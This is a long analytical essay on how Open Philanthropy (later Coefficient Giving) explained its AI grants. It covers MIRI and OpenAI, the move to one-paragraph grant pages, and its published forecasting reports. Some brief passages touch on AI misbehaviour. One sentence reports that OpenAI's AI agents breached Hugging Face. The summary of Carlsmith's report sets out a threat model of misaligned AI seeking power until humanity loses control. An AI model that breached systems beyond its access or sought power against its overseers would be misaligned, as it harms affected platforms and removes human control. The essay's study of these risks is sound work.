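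The replies corrected his account of MIRI's argument, but nobody in the exchange gave a new probability. In a LessWrong thread, *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a participant defended funding MIRI on the grounds that no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. The dispute continued, and Rice and Manheim (2022) tried to sort out the arguments in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

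### The larger MIRI grant

Dewey thought that MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to do more of this research. But later in 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called this by far the largest contribution it had received to date.

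Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction, the result that external reviewers couldn't see in 2016, from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now thought there was a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

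The earlier page helps readers see that Open Philanthropy hadn't reversed its general verdict and that one review accounted for much of the change. But readers can't judge how much that review should count, because Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher, reproduce the review on the page, or say how many comparable researchers it had asked. If one in ten such researchers would admire the work whatever its value, a funder that asked ten of them would find at least one admirer about 65% of the time.

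Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years, which a committee decided on. By then Open Philanthropy no longer wrote at length about most grants, and MIRI kept most of its new research private. Since the original assessment, deep learning has come to dominate AI, the situation in which the advisers expected MIRI's agenda to help least.

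### The case for a seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which it would give $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. In Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), staff wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

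Open Philanthropy expected the leading AI laboratories to strongly influence whether safety research flourished and how governments dealt with AI. It wanted a close relationship with a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, fitted this description best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more work on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn about the field and get to know its best researchers.

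Staff expected the size of the grant to surprise people. They thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They added that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking". Muehlhauser later recommended this kind of admission in his guidance.

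Unlike the MIRI page, the OpenAI page has no section on risks and reservations, although the grant was 60 times larger. Staff did mention that they had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, and that they wouldn't be surprised by new disagreements. They didn't discuss whether the grant might speed up a race to build powerful AI, or what would happen if Karnofsky had little influence on the board.

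### Relationships between funder and grantee

Open Philanthropy said under the heading "Relationship disclosures" that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The disclosure matters to the case for the grant because staff based their view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fit "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. Staff also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, but didn't report what any of them said about OpenAI.

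Open Philanthropy didn't explain on the page how it had handled the conflict. According to GiveWell's (2017) transcript of a June 2017 event in San Francisco, Karnofsky said that he and Cari Tuna gave final approval to grants. Readers of the OpenAI page can't tell whether he stepped aside for this grant, or whether anybody without ties to OpenAI had argued against it. In the MIRI review, Open Philanthropy had handled a smaller conflict more visibly, by avoiding older work that Christiano might have helped write. But because the reviewers were anonymous, outsiders couldn't look for other connections.

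### What critics did with the OpenAI page

The blogger Ben Hoffman criticised the grant in three posts in spring 2017, and others raised objections in the comments. Some of these objections relied on information from the grant page, while others could have been made from the basic facts alone.

| Objection | What the critic needed to know |
|---|---|
| OpenAI makes a race with DeepMind more likely, so supporting it is dangerous | The name of the grantee |
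| The grant is a snub to MIRI, which received a sixtieth as much | The two amounts |
| A board seat this cheap must have a hidden price | The amount, the seat and OpenAI's $1 billion in pledges |
| Facebook's AI laboratory also aims at human-level AI, so the shortlist of two is too short | The criteria on the page |
| Open Philanthropy didn't compare OpenAI with other safety groups | The case on the page |
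| A funder wary of dominating its grantees shouldn't buy influence over one | A footnote on the page |
| The grant looks like nepotism | The relationships, which the page disclosed |

In the first post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that a strong competitor would pressure DeepMind to rush, and that OpenAI's habit of sharing results would help less careful groups. This objection would have been just as strong if Open Philanthropy had published only one line about the grant, but the grant page did show that staff had not answered it.

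In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) then claimed that $30 million was too little to matter to OpenAI, so OpenAI must really have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Commenters suggested other explanations, including that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other group could absorb it. Hoffman replied that this contradicted the grant page, where staff had written that the main benefits would come from the partnership rather than the money. Because Open Philanthropy had committed itself to one explanation in writing, its defenders found it harder to invent others.

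The longest post, Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, cited a footnote in which staff worried that a grantee might become dependent on a dominant funder and receive distorted guidance. Hoffman thought this worry was inconsistent with buying a board seat. But the footnote was about supplying a large share of a group's budget, and OpenAI had plenty of other money, so the contradiction is weaker than he suggested. He had a stronger point when he asked what record showed that Karnofsky's judgement would improve OpenAI, since staff had offered none.

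Sarah Constantin raised the objection about nepotism in a comment on Hoffman's first post. She accepted that friends often work together, but thought the decision should also pass some impersonal test. She added that influence on a board is exercised in private, so the funder would find it much harder to show the public that its money had done good. Of all the critics, she best predicted how difficult it would be to judge the grant later.

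Christiano replied there in a personal capacity. He agreed that OpenAI wasn't investing much in alignment at the time, but thought it about as plausible that another well-intentioned laboratory would help coordination as that it would harm it. Karnofsky came closest to giving an official answer at a New York event in May, the transcript of which GiveWell (2017) published. He said that much of the best AI research was moving into industry and that Open Philanthropy couldn't really fund safety work at Google Brain or DeepMind, but that OpenAI was "basically an industry non-profit", so a grant and a board seat were possible. This is a better reason for choosing OpenAI over DeepMind than any on the grant page, but it doesn't address the danger of a race or the conflicts of interest.

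### The OpenAI grant in hindsight

Staff had listed three main questions for follow-up: whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or their own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether they still agreed with its leaders about risk. They planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years.

OpenAI remained a leading laboratory, so Open Philanthropy was right about how important it could become. OpenAI's relations with people who worried about AI risk are harder to interpret. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario and Daniela Amodei left and helped found a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021, the year Karnofsky left OpenAI's board. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who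 then lost their seats.

The nonprofit that received the grant is now a foundation with a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* values the foundation at roughly $130 billion, most of it on paper. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved this structure in October 2025. According to Inside Philanthropy (2026), most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to hold to its mission. A funder that wanted better governance at OpenAI could hardly call this a clear success, but it doesn't show that Karnofsky's board seat was useless, because we don't know whether OpenAI would have taken fewer precautions without him.

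Little in the public record answers that question. In a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter noted that a board member's impact is generally hard to establish, and that legal limits might prevent people from sharing what they know. Another recalled that Altman had treated the seat as a friendly invitation, not as something to sell for a grant. That would weaken the idea that Open Philanthropy bought the seat, but it would also make the purpose of the $30 million less clear.

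When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant several years later, Karnofsky said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance "at a crucial early time in their development". He also acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. In his remark about governance, he described the seat's purpose but did not name a decision that it changed.

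By July 2025, the grant page (Open Philanthropy, 2017) still had no answers to the three follow-up questions. Sometime after April 2024, Open Philanthropy had added two sentences explaining that the grant was not an investment and that it had no equity in OpenAI. The clarification is useful, but the page doesn't note the change and still carries only its 2017 publication date.

Outsiders can therefore use the page to judge whether OpenAI was an important laboratory, but not whether it was worth spending $30 million to influence it. Staff gave no probability that the partnership would succeed and no example of a decision they expected Karnofsky to change. They could, for instance, have predicted how many people OpenAI would employ on alignment by 2020 with and without the partnership. Nobody could have observed the second number, but readers could have compared the first with what happened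 and asked Open Philanthropy to defend the difference.

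## How Open Philanthropy stopped explaining most grants

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published a detailed writeup of most of its grants, in which staff generally set out their hopes and reservations. When staff wrote very little about a grant, they linked to a standing page that explained why Open Philanthropy made exceptions. Writing took staff time, and some grantees were uncomfortable with what staff wanted to say. Staff also wanted to stay quiet in such cases "without it standing out as extremely unusual". If nearly every grant had a long page, a short one would suggest a problem with the grantee. Giving every short page the same explanation avoided that, but readers then couldn't tell whether staff had lacked time or had left out something the grantee was uncomfortable with.

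### Karnofsky's reasons for explaining less

On 16 September 2016, Karnofsky announced that staff had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He argued that Open Philanthropy, unlike GiveWell, didn't exist to advise the public, and also gave several practical reasons.

One reason was that the cases for grants had become too complex to explain. Open Philanthropy had hired specialists and relied heavily on outside experts, so staff could efficiently share less and less of why they believed something. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, and colleagues had spent additional time on them. He still considered the posts only a broad outline, well short of GiveWell's case for a top charity.

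The 70 hours are weaker evidence of how much work a grant page takes than they seem. Karnofsky spent them making the case for a whole field, which Open Philanthropy had to do only once. A page about one research group could link to that case. GiveWell's top charity reviews were also a very demanding comparison, and short labels of the kind Muehlhauser later recommended would have taken far less work.

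Karnofsky also saw less benefit in publishing, because general readers didn't have the full case and so seldom offered useful criticism. Staff got most of their useful criticism from people who already knew the subject. This reasoning is partly circular, since publishing only an outline limits how useful readers' criticism can be.

In policy work, a detailed account of a grantee's plans could also help opponents anticipate them. Staff might face harassment, or readers might misunderstand Open Philanthropy so badly that it became less attractive as an employer or funder. On AI, Karnofsky worried that some people would see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and hostile to technology, and that others would see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident. These are good reasons for discretion about a lobbying campaign, but the new policy also applied to work such as a mathematics project whose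 results the grantee intends to publish, where the reasons are much weaker.

The last reason was that programme officers stopped writing for the public. They had previously written one document that both recommended a grant to colleagues and explained it to outsiders. Now they wrote only the internal document, and other staff wrote the public version. This gave programme officers more time for their main job, but it made every public page extra work, because the page no longer doubled as Open Philanthropy's own record. Outsiders had been reading roughly the case that persuaded Open Philanthropy, but now they read a separate account by someone else. GiveWell has since moved in the opposite direction and requires a draft of the public page before it approves a grant.

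Karnofsky described the immediate changes as relatively minor. Staff would still write in detail about many grants, choosing those that best represented their thinking or seemed interesting. For most others, the grants database would list the date, amount and recipient, with a link to the focus area. In rare cases, staff would delay publishing even that. They would also maintain pages on the strategy for each focus area, blog about major changes of mind, review each year's work, publish notes of some conversations, and share more with people they trusted.

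Karnofsky also proposed that Open Philanthropy use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested that the organisation disclosed nearly everything, and favour "openness" and "information sharing" instead. These terms were more accurate, but they also made it easier to stop explaining grants without appearing to break a principle. A funder that publishes research reports and a grants database is open in his sense even if it gives no reasons for any of its grants.

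### What Karnofsky had learned from the public

Five months later, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky (2017) explained how far his views had moved. In 2007 he had accused large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential of "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". At the time, he believed useful knowledge was so widely spread that the best way to find the truth was to publish everything and invite everyone to comment.

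After nearly a decade of public writing, he struggled to think of cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed the staff's views. Staff did get valuable criticism, but it came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually formed some relationship with the staff. Careless public writing could damage those relationships. He also thought that many people looked for quotations to use in bad faith, and that many others never corrected the first impression those quotations gave them.

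Karnofsky conceded that outsiders could explain his change of mind more simply, by saying that he valued openness when he needed information from others and valued it less once he could usually get it in private. He thought this was part of the truth, but not the main part. He also allowed that critics might sometimes have been right when staff learned nothing from them. So his experience is good evidence that public comments rarely changed Open Philanthropy's views, but weaker evidence that the comments rarely gave it good reason to change them.

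One commenter replied that public writing produces well-informed critics, because people read it, become interested and then get to know the staff. Another added that if readers stop counting as "the public" once they contact staff privately, public writing will look useless almost by definition. Karnofsky agreed that public writing sometimes attracted critics this way, but he thought this justified sharing enough to attract them, rather than explaining every decision. The later dispute over deworming fits the pattern, since the critics started from GiveWell's public spreadsheet and then got in touch.

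Other commenters objected that he had mostly counted benefits to Open Philanthropy. One said its published research had saved them months of work. But the commenters' examples were mostly research overviews and conversation notes, so they support publishing research more than publishing long grant pages.

A more critical commenter thought Karnofsky got few useful responses because he wrote too cautiously. The commenter compared four GiveWell or Open Philanthropy posts that seemed vague with four that made specific claims. The vague posts had drawn 1, 1, 6 and 8 comments, an average of 4, and the specific ones 17, 14, 27 and 7, an average of about 16. The comparison isn't fair, because the commenter chose the posts, and three of the four specific ones were GiveWell's, which may have had more talkative readers. Comment counts also don't measure quality. But the post with 27 comments was Open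 Philanthropy's own explanation of a set of grants, for campaigns against keeping hens in cages, so readers would evidently discuss grants when they had something definite to respond to.

### Grilo's count

The best measurement of how short the pages became is by Vasco Grilo, an Effective Altruism Forum user. In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants* (2024), Grilo took the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas as of 17 February 2024 and counted the paragraphs on its page. He left out headings and standard lines, such as the investigator's name or a reference to earlier support, and counted a bulleted list as one paragraph.

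The 30 grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars, and their pages averaged 2.50 paragraphs. Twenty-three of the pages had only one paragraph, so the other seven must have averaged about 7.4 paragraphs. Open Philanthropy therefore explained a few of its largest grants at some length and wrote almost nothing about the rest.

Grilo counted paragraphs, and one paragraph can contain several reasons. Only a few of the 30 areas relate to AI. He also gave no matching count for grants made before September 2016, so the evidence of a decline is Open Philanthropy's own statement that detailed writeups used to be normal. But he looked at the largest grants, which a funder has most reason to explain, so the typical page may well have been as short or shorter.

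### AI grants from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Open Philanthropy made four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. It named Nick Beckstead as the investigator, but added that he had reviewed the grant page rather than written it, and that Redwood's staff had also reviewed it. Karnofsky had described this division of labour in 2016. The page gave the amount and a one-sentence description of Redwood's work.

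In 2022 Redwood received another $10.7 million, more than twenty times MIRI's 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the money was for general support over 18 months, that Redwood was "a nonprofit research institution focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests", and that the grant followed the 2021 support and was part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It didn't say what Redwood had achieved with the first $9.42 million, whether anyone had doubts, or what might lead Open Philanthropy to stop funding it.

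The texts of several larger AI grants from 2025 are similar. Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from the funder's database, has them on its pages *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* and *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*. FAR.AI does AI safety research and runs events for the field, while Palisade studies dangerous AI abilities such as hacking and deception.

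| Grant | Amount | Purpose given | Reasons for choosing the grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, April 2025 | $6.65 million over two years | Events, outreach and other programmes to build and coordinate AI safety research and governance | None |
| FAR.AI, September 2025 | $28.675 million over three years | A larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team | None |
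| Palisade Research, 2025 | $2.12 million in two grants | General support | None |

None of the three texts gives a reason for the grant, a reservation or a level of confidence. The three grants are a small, non-random sample, but they total more than $37 million. The stated purposes do let anyone check whether FAR.AI launched its fellowship and built a governance team. But readers can't tell why Open Philanthropy wanted FAR.AI to expand so much within five months of the April grant, or whether it had considered paying another group to do the same work.

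Grants grew again in 2026. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI had brought Redwood in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving's assessment of Redwood would help outsiders judge how far to trust that kind of investigation.

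A much larger sum went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation formerly called Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives details that the short database texts of 2025 don't. The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power, and it includes a small budget for regranting. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

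Resolution also argued that the work is timely because AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical research, and because theory offers more ways to check their answers than experiments that simply push up a score. Coefficient Giving may have found these arguments convincing, but the announcement doesn't cover which ones persuaded it, how confident it was, or what worried its staff. The best clue is the conditions on the $52 million, which suggest that the funder wasn't sure how fast Resolution could hire. The grant is 320 times the size of the 2016 grant to MIRI, when outsiders could read expert reviews of MIRI's papers.

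The funder does still explain some large commitments. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), published on 30 November, gives Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending faster on global health. Coefficient Giving expected much more philanthropic money to arrive in the coming years, and wanted to pay for good programmes now and prepare opportunities for later donors. The post also explains the choice of malaria and what the decision meant for other funders. Global health decisions are easier to explain, though, because Coefficient Giving can rely on GiveWell's published analysis.

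### The case for short pages

Grilo put his question to Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, in *AMA* (Tremlett and Bollard, 2024), an open question session on the forum in May 2024. Bollard thought the criticism was fair, but he also thought the drawbacks of longer pages would outweigh the benefits. Staff would have to write them and agree on the wording with each grantee. Groups would share less confidential information if they expected it to appear online, and readers might quote rough cost-effectiveness estimates as if they were firm. He expected few people to read the pages, and most of those readers to have little influence over large donations or a charity's decisions.

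Bollard had seen some of these problems himself. His programme used to publish grantees' applications with their permission, so applicants left things out or wrote a second version for the public. When the Guardian applied for money to report on factory farming, the meat industry used the published application as evidence that the newspaper was biased and only wanted the money.

That is a real drawback, and the most concrete one anyone raised in these discussions. But it came from publishing an applicant's own words, while Grilo was mainly asking for a few paragraphs by the funder. It also involved an industry with an obvious interest in discrediting the grantee. Some AI policy groups have opponents like that, but a team that studies how to verify mathematical claims about AI systems probably doesn't.

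When Grilo asked whether GiveWell should publish less too, Bollard replied that GiveWell differed because it tries to influence many individual donors. That difference has since narrowed. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than twice as much money from donors other than Good Ventures as in 2024. Donors who work with Coefficient Giving can ask its staff for their reasons, but those who give independently can't count on an answer.

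Staff time has also become scarcer. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers could find and vet projects for them. Writing public pages takes time away from investigating grants. But this shortage also makes published assessments more valuable, because other donors can use them instead of repeating the investigation.

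### Would readers punish honest mistakes?

Mathias Kirk Bonde, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought them pretty good, called it a travesty that so many valuable analyses stayed private. In his reply to Grilo, he blamed readers' expectations. He offered to bet that if Open Philanthropy published its analyses, somebody would find factual errors that any expert could have caught, a commenter would call the work irresponsible and demand to know why nobody had responded, and then another post would cite the episode as proof that the leaders of effective altruism were incompetent.

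In Bonde's scenario, the errors are real but wouldn't have been worth the time to fix in advance. Others correct them for the funder, but its reputation suffers. He added that if nobody could find an important error in the published analyses, he would conclude that Open Philanthropy was spending too long on them. He proposed a culture "high in criticism, but low in judgement". The damage to the funder's reputation is an example of Van Nostrand's tax on legibility, which a funder can avoid by staying silent.

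The commenter cata replied that Bonde had too little faith in readers. GiveWell's spreadsheets attract plenty of nitpicking, but cata trusted GiveWell more because of the spreadsheets. Grilo thought the danger applied mainly to organisations with uncertain funding, and Open Philanthropy was not one of them. Karnofsky had already answered part of this in 2017, when he wrote that a good reputation helped with hiring and access to experts. But he had also said that he didn't mind accurate criticism and wanted more of it.

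Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that Open Philanthropy could publish something longer than one paragraph but well short of a complete internal analysis, which Grilo hadn't asked for. He thought an error in a five-paragraph summary was more likely to matter than the average error in a 30-page document, since the summary would contain the most important claims. He also questioned Bonde's assumption that preventing errors isn't worth the effort, since it would be wrong if a few errors were serious enough to change a grant.

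The size of the grants strengthens Jason's point. The average grant in Grilo's sample was $14.2 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a grant that size from being completely wasted is worth $14,200, which would pay for a good deal of writing. Karnofsky's experience suggests that the chance is low, but even a low chance can justify the expense.

David T, who also replied to Bonde, noted that silence hadn't protected Open Philanthropy in one well-known dispute, where people were arguing about a grant before the funder had published even a paragraph on it. He thought fuller explanations would discourage hopeless applications and help other donors decide what to fund. He suggested publishing parts of the original application, which would take almost no extra work. Manifund, a smaller funder, already posts applications publicly. Bollard's experience with the Guardian is the best reason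 to be cautious about publishing applications, though it is less of a problem for a few paragraphs that the funder writes itself.

### Random samples and confidential reviewers

Jason also suggested that funders that make many modest grants write up a random tenth of them, chosen after the decisions so that grantmakers couldn't take special care over the ones they would have to explain. Grilo thought this would be more than half as valuable as explaining every grant. Jason aimed the suggestion at smaller funders, but for the 226 AI safety grants that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found for Coefficient Giving in 2025, it would mean about 23 writeups. GiveWell published more than twice as many grant pages in eight months of that year. The sample would stay representative only if the funder couldn't quietly replace awkward grants, so the funder would need to state how many it had left out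 and roughly why.

Some months after Grilo's post, another forum user suggested a compromise in which Open Philanthropy would publish nothing but would let outside reviewers examine its grants under confidentiality agreements. The reviewers, who might be independent researchers, academics, forecasters or nonprofit executives, would look for blind spots in the staff's reasoning. The user had found no mention of external reviewers in Open Philanthropy's description of its grantmaking process, but acknowledged that staff might already consult such people informally.

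Open Philanthropy's outside reviews of MIRI in 2016 were similar, except that it published several of them. Under the new proposal, reviewers could see confidential evidence, so they might catch errors that the public couldn't. But the public would learn nothing about the reasons for a grant, and would have to trust that the funder had chosen critical reviewers and listened to them. The reviewers also aren't fully independent if the funder pays them and can decide not to invite them back. They could reduce that problem, without revealing anything sensitive, by publishing a short annual statement of how many grants they examined and how often they disagreed.

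Grilo replied that publishing edited applications would take less work. A commenter from 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that campaigns on medical research, said the group had published its latest proposal to Open Philanthropy with minor redactions. The commenter thought making proposals public by default would probably be good, but warned that advocacy groups might write less frankly and that publishing only some proposals could draw attention to the controversial ones left out. Open Philanthropy had made its old exceptions page partly to prevent this kind of suspicion about omissions.

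### Which of the 2016 promises still hold

In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy still maintained its grants database, which listed a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date for each grant, including grants as small as $77,000 for research scholarships at AI Safety Argentina. Staff also correct the entries. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* includes a note that the grant amount changed in May 2025.

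Coefficient Giving also still writes about its broader thinking. It launched a Substack newsletter, intended as the "front page" of its thought, with a selection of staff writing. Its research reports and funding calls are often far more detailed than its grant pages. The promise to publish conversation notes was looser, because staff would decide which ones were interesting enough. An early example of these notes is Open Philanthropy (2017), which summarises a conversation in which Muehlhauser asked Bollard about the history of the animal welfare movement.

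Karnofsky had promised that the annual review would cover the past year's work and the plans for the next. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger chose to write "a more personal reflection this year", on subjects such as the value of early bets and the pace of AI progress. When he introduced the letter, Berger (2026) reported that total giving had risen by more than 50%, to over $1 billion. The letter shows readers how the chief executive thinks, which was one of Karnofsky's main aims in 2016, but a personal reflection commits the organisation to less than a yearly comparison of plans with results.

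The promise to write in detail about many grants is the one the funder has kept least. By 2024 most of the largest grants had a single paragraph each, and since mid-2025 a database entry has replaced the separate page. Karnofsky had left room for this, since he expected to keep revising the funder's practices and never specified how many grants "many" meant. He also promised to share more with trusted parties, but outsiders can't check whether staff do that. Those private conversations may now be the only way anyone outside Coefficient Giving learns the reasons for a particular AI grant.

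## What Open Philanthropy published instead: research reports, funding calls and forecasts

When Karnofsky argued in 2016 for explaining fewer grants, he assumed that readers would still get most of the benefit from an account of the big picture. Open Philanthropy published such an account for AI. From 2020 to 2023, its staff released long reports on when transformative AI might arrive, whether people might lose control of it and how quickly it might improve. Staff also wrote funding calls, described their AI governance grants as a group and scored their own forecasts. If Karnofsky's assumption was right, someone who reads all this should be able to work out roughly why the funder chose its AI grantees, and which premise to dispute if they disagree.

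### Cotra's report on timelines

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted her work on AI timelines as a draft of more than 200 pages. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the draft might contain errors and didn't yet reflect the funder's "institutional view". She released a Python model with it, and readers could see other people's forecasts for the model's inputs.

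Cotra's model compares the computation that developers could afford in a given year with the computation they would need to train transformative AI. What they can afford depends on how much they spend, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount required. Cotra estimated the amount needed using several "biological anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she left 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of around 2050.

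Cotra told readers that she had researched algorithmic progress less than her other inputs, and her estimate of it turned out to be wrong. She based it mainly on a study of image recognition, in which a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy. At that rate, the computation needed halves about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built, and she expected many readers to disagree with this adjustment.

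The blogger nostalgebraist argued that this elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and pointed out that the input for algorithmic progress had little support. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than the model assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated important inputs as single numbers rather than ranges.

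Scott Alexander checked the inputs against later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation. But algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed, and "effective" computation, which combines all the inputs, had grown 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the gap AI had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. He concluded that correcting the algorithmic input alone would have brought the forecast very close to what people expected in 2026.

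Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had made a more basic objection. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander found no such shift by 2026, though Yudkowsky had been right that 2050 was too late. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that estimating the computation needed for advanced AI is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the choice of anchors made little difference, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

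In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. Her main reason was that AI might only need to automate AI research, rather than science in general, to have a transformative effect. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She disclosed a possible bias towards updating too slowly, because a big revision would make her earlier work look worse.

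She also considered what the new forecast, one of Open Philanthropy's best-documented changes of mind, meant for spending. In theory it was a reason to favour AI over areas such as biosecurity, but she expected no change in practice, because the funder already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could find and evaluate grants for.

### Carlsmith on power-seeking and Davidson on takeoff

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the risk into six claims about the period to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. This makes the report easier to check, because readers need only multiply the six numbers.

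| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem will grow until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
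| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points increases it to 12%, so modest disagreements about each figure can together change the result substantially.

Open Philanthropy published outside reviews of the report, which let readers compare Carlsmith's numbers with those of people who disagreed. Nate Soares of MIRI put the total at about 77%, which required him to give every claim at least 77%, including the two that Carlsmith put at 40%. Readers can therefore see that Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure, not just about when AI would arrive. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

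Tom Davidson's 2023 report extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. He mainly wanted to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it, and he thought there was a 50% chance it would take less than three years.

In 2025 John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, into Davidson's model. Alexander reports that most of the faults Crox found also applied to Cotra's, and that the corrected model gave a date of 2030. Crox, an outsider, could make the revision because Davidson had published a working model. The essayist Matt Beard objected to the approach itself, arguing that nobody can learn much about future AI by reasoning from so little data.

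Critics could substitute their own numbers and dispute the arguments in the three reports, and two of the authors publicly changed their estimates. On these questions, Open Philanthropy practised reasoning transparency about as well as GiveWell did on deworming.

### Did the reports explain the grants?

In December 2025, people publicly disputed whether these publications also explained the funder's choices. In the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) charged that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views on timelines and risk, that these views had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He cited Cotra's report as an example and asked people to correct him.

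One commenter in Yudkowsky's thread wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff had expected AI sooner than the reports suggested and put the risk above 10%. In this commenter's view, staff also thought they could do more about scenarios with short timelines and high risk, so most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at them. Another commenter had found Carlsmith's paper "silly at the time" and believed that most people working on AI grants at Open Philanthropy gave higher estimates than Carlsmith did.

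A third recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the funder, who took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept confidential. They feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of two unnamed speakers, but it suggests why the public picture might have differed from the private one.

Cotra's defenders also pointed out that she had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Open Philanthropy had been bolder than most forecasters outside the field. In 2022, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected the largest run in 2024 to cost $35 million.

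The commenters may well be right about what staff believed. But neither Yudkowsky, who had followed the funder closely for years, nor other readers could settle the question from hundreds of pages of research, and they needed former insiders to tell them. A sentence in each large grant writeup, such as "we think this matters mainly if transformative AI arrives before 2035", would have been better evidence than any of the reports, because it would have linked a belief to a specific grant.

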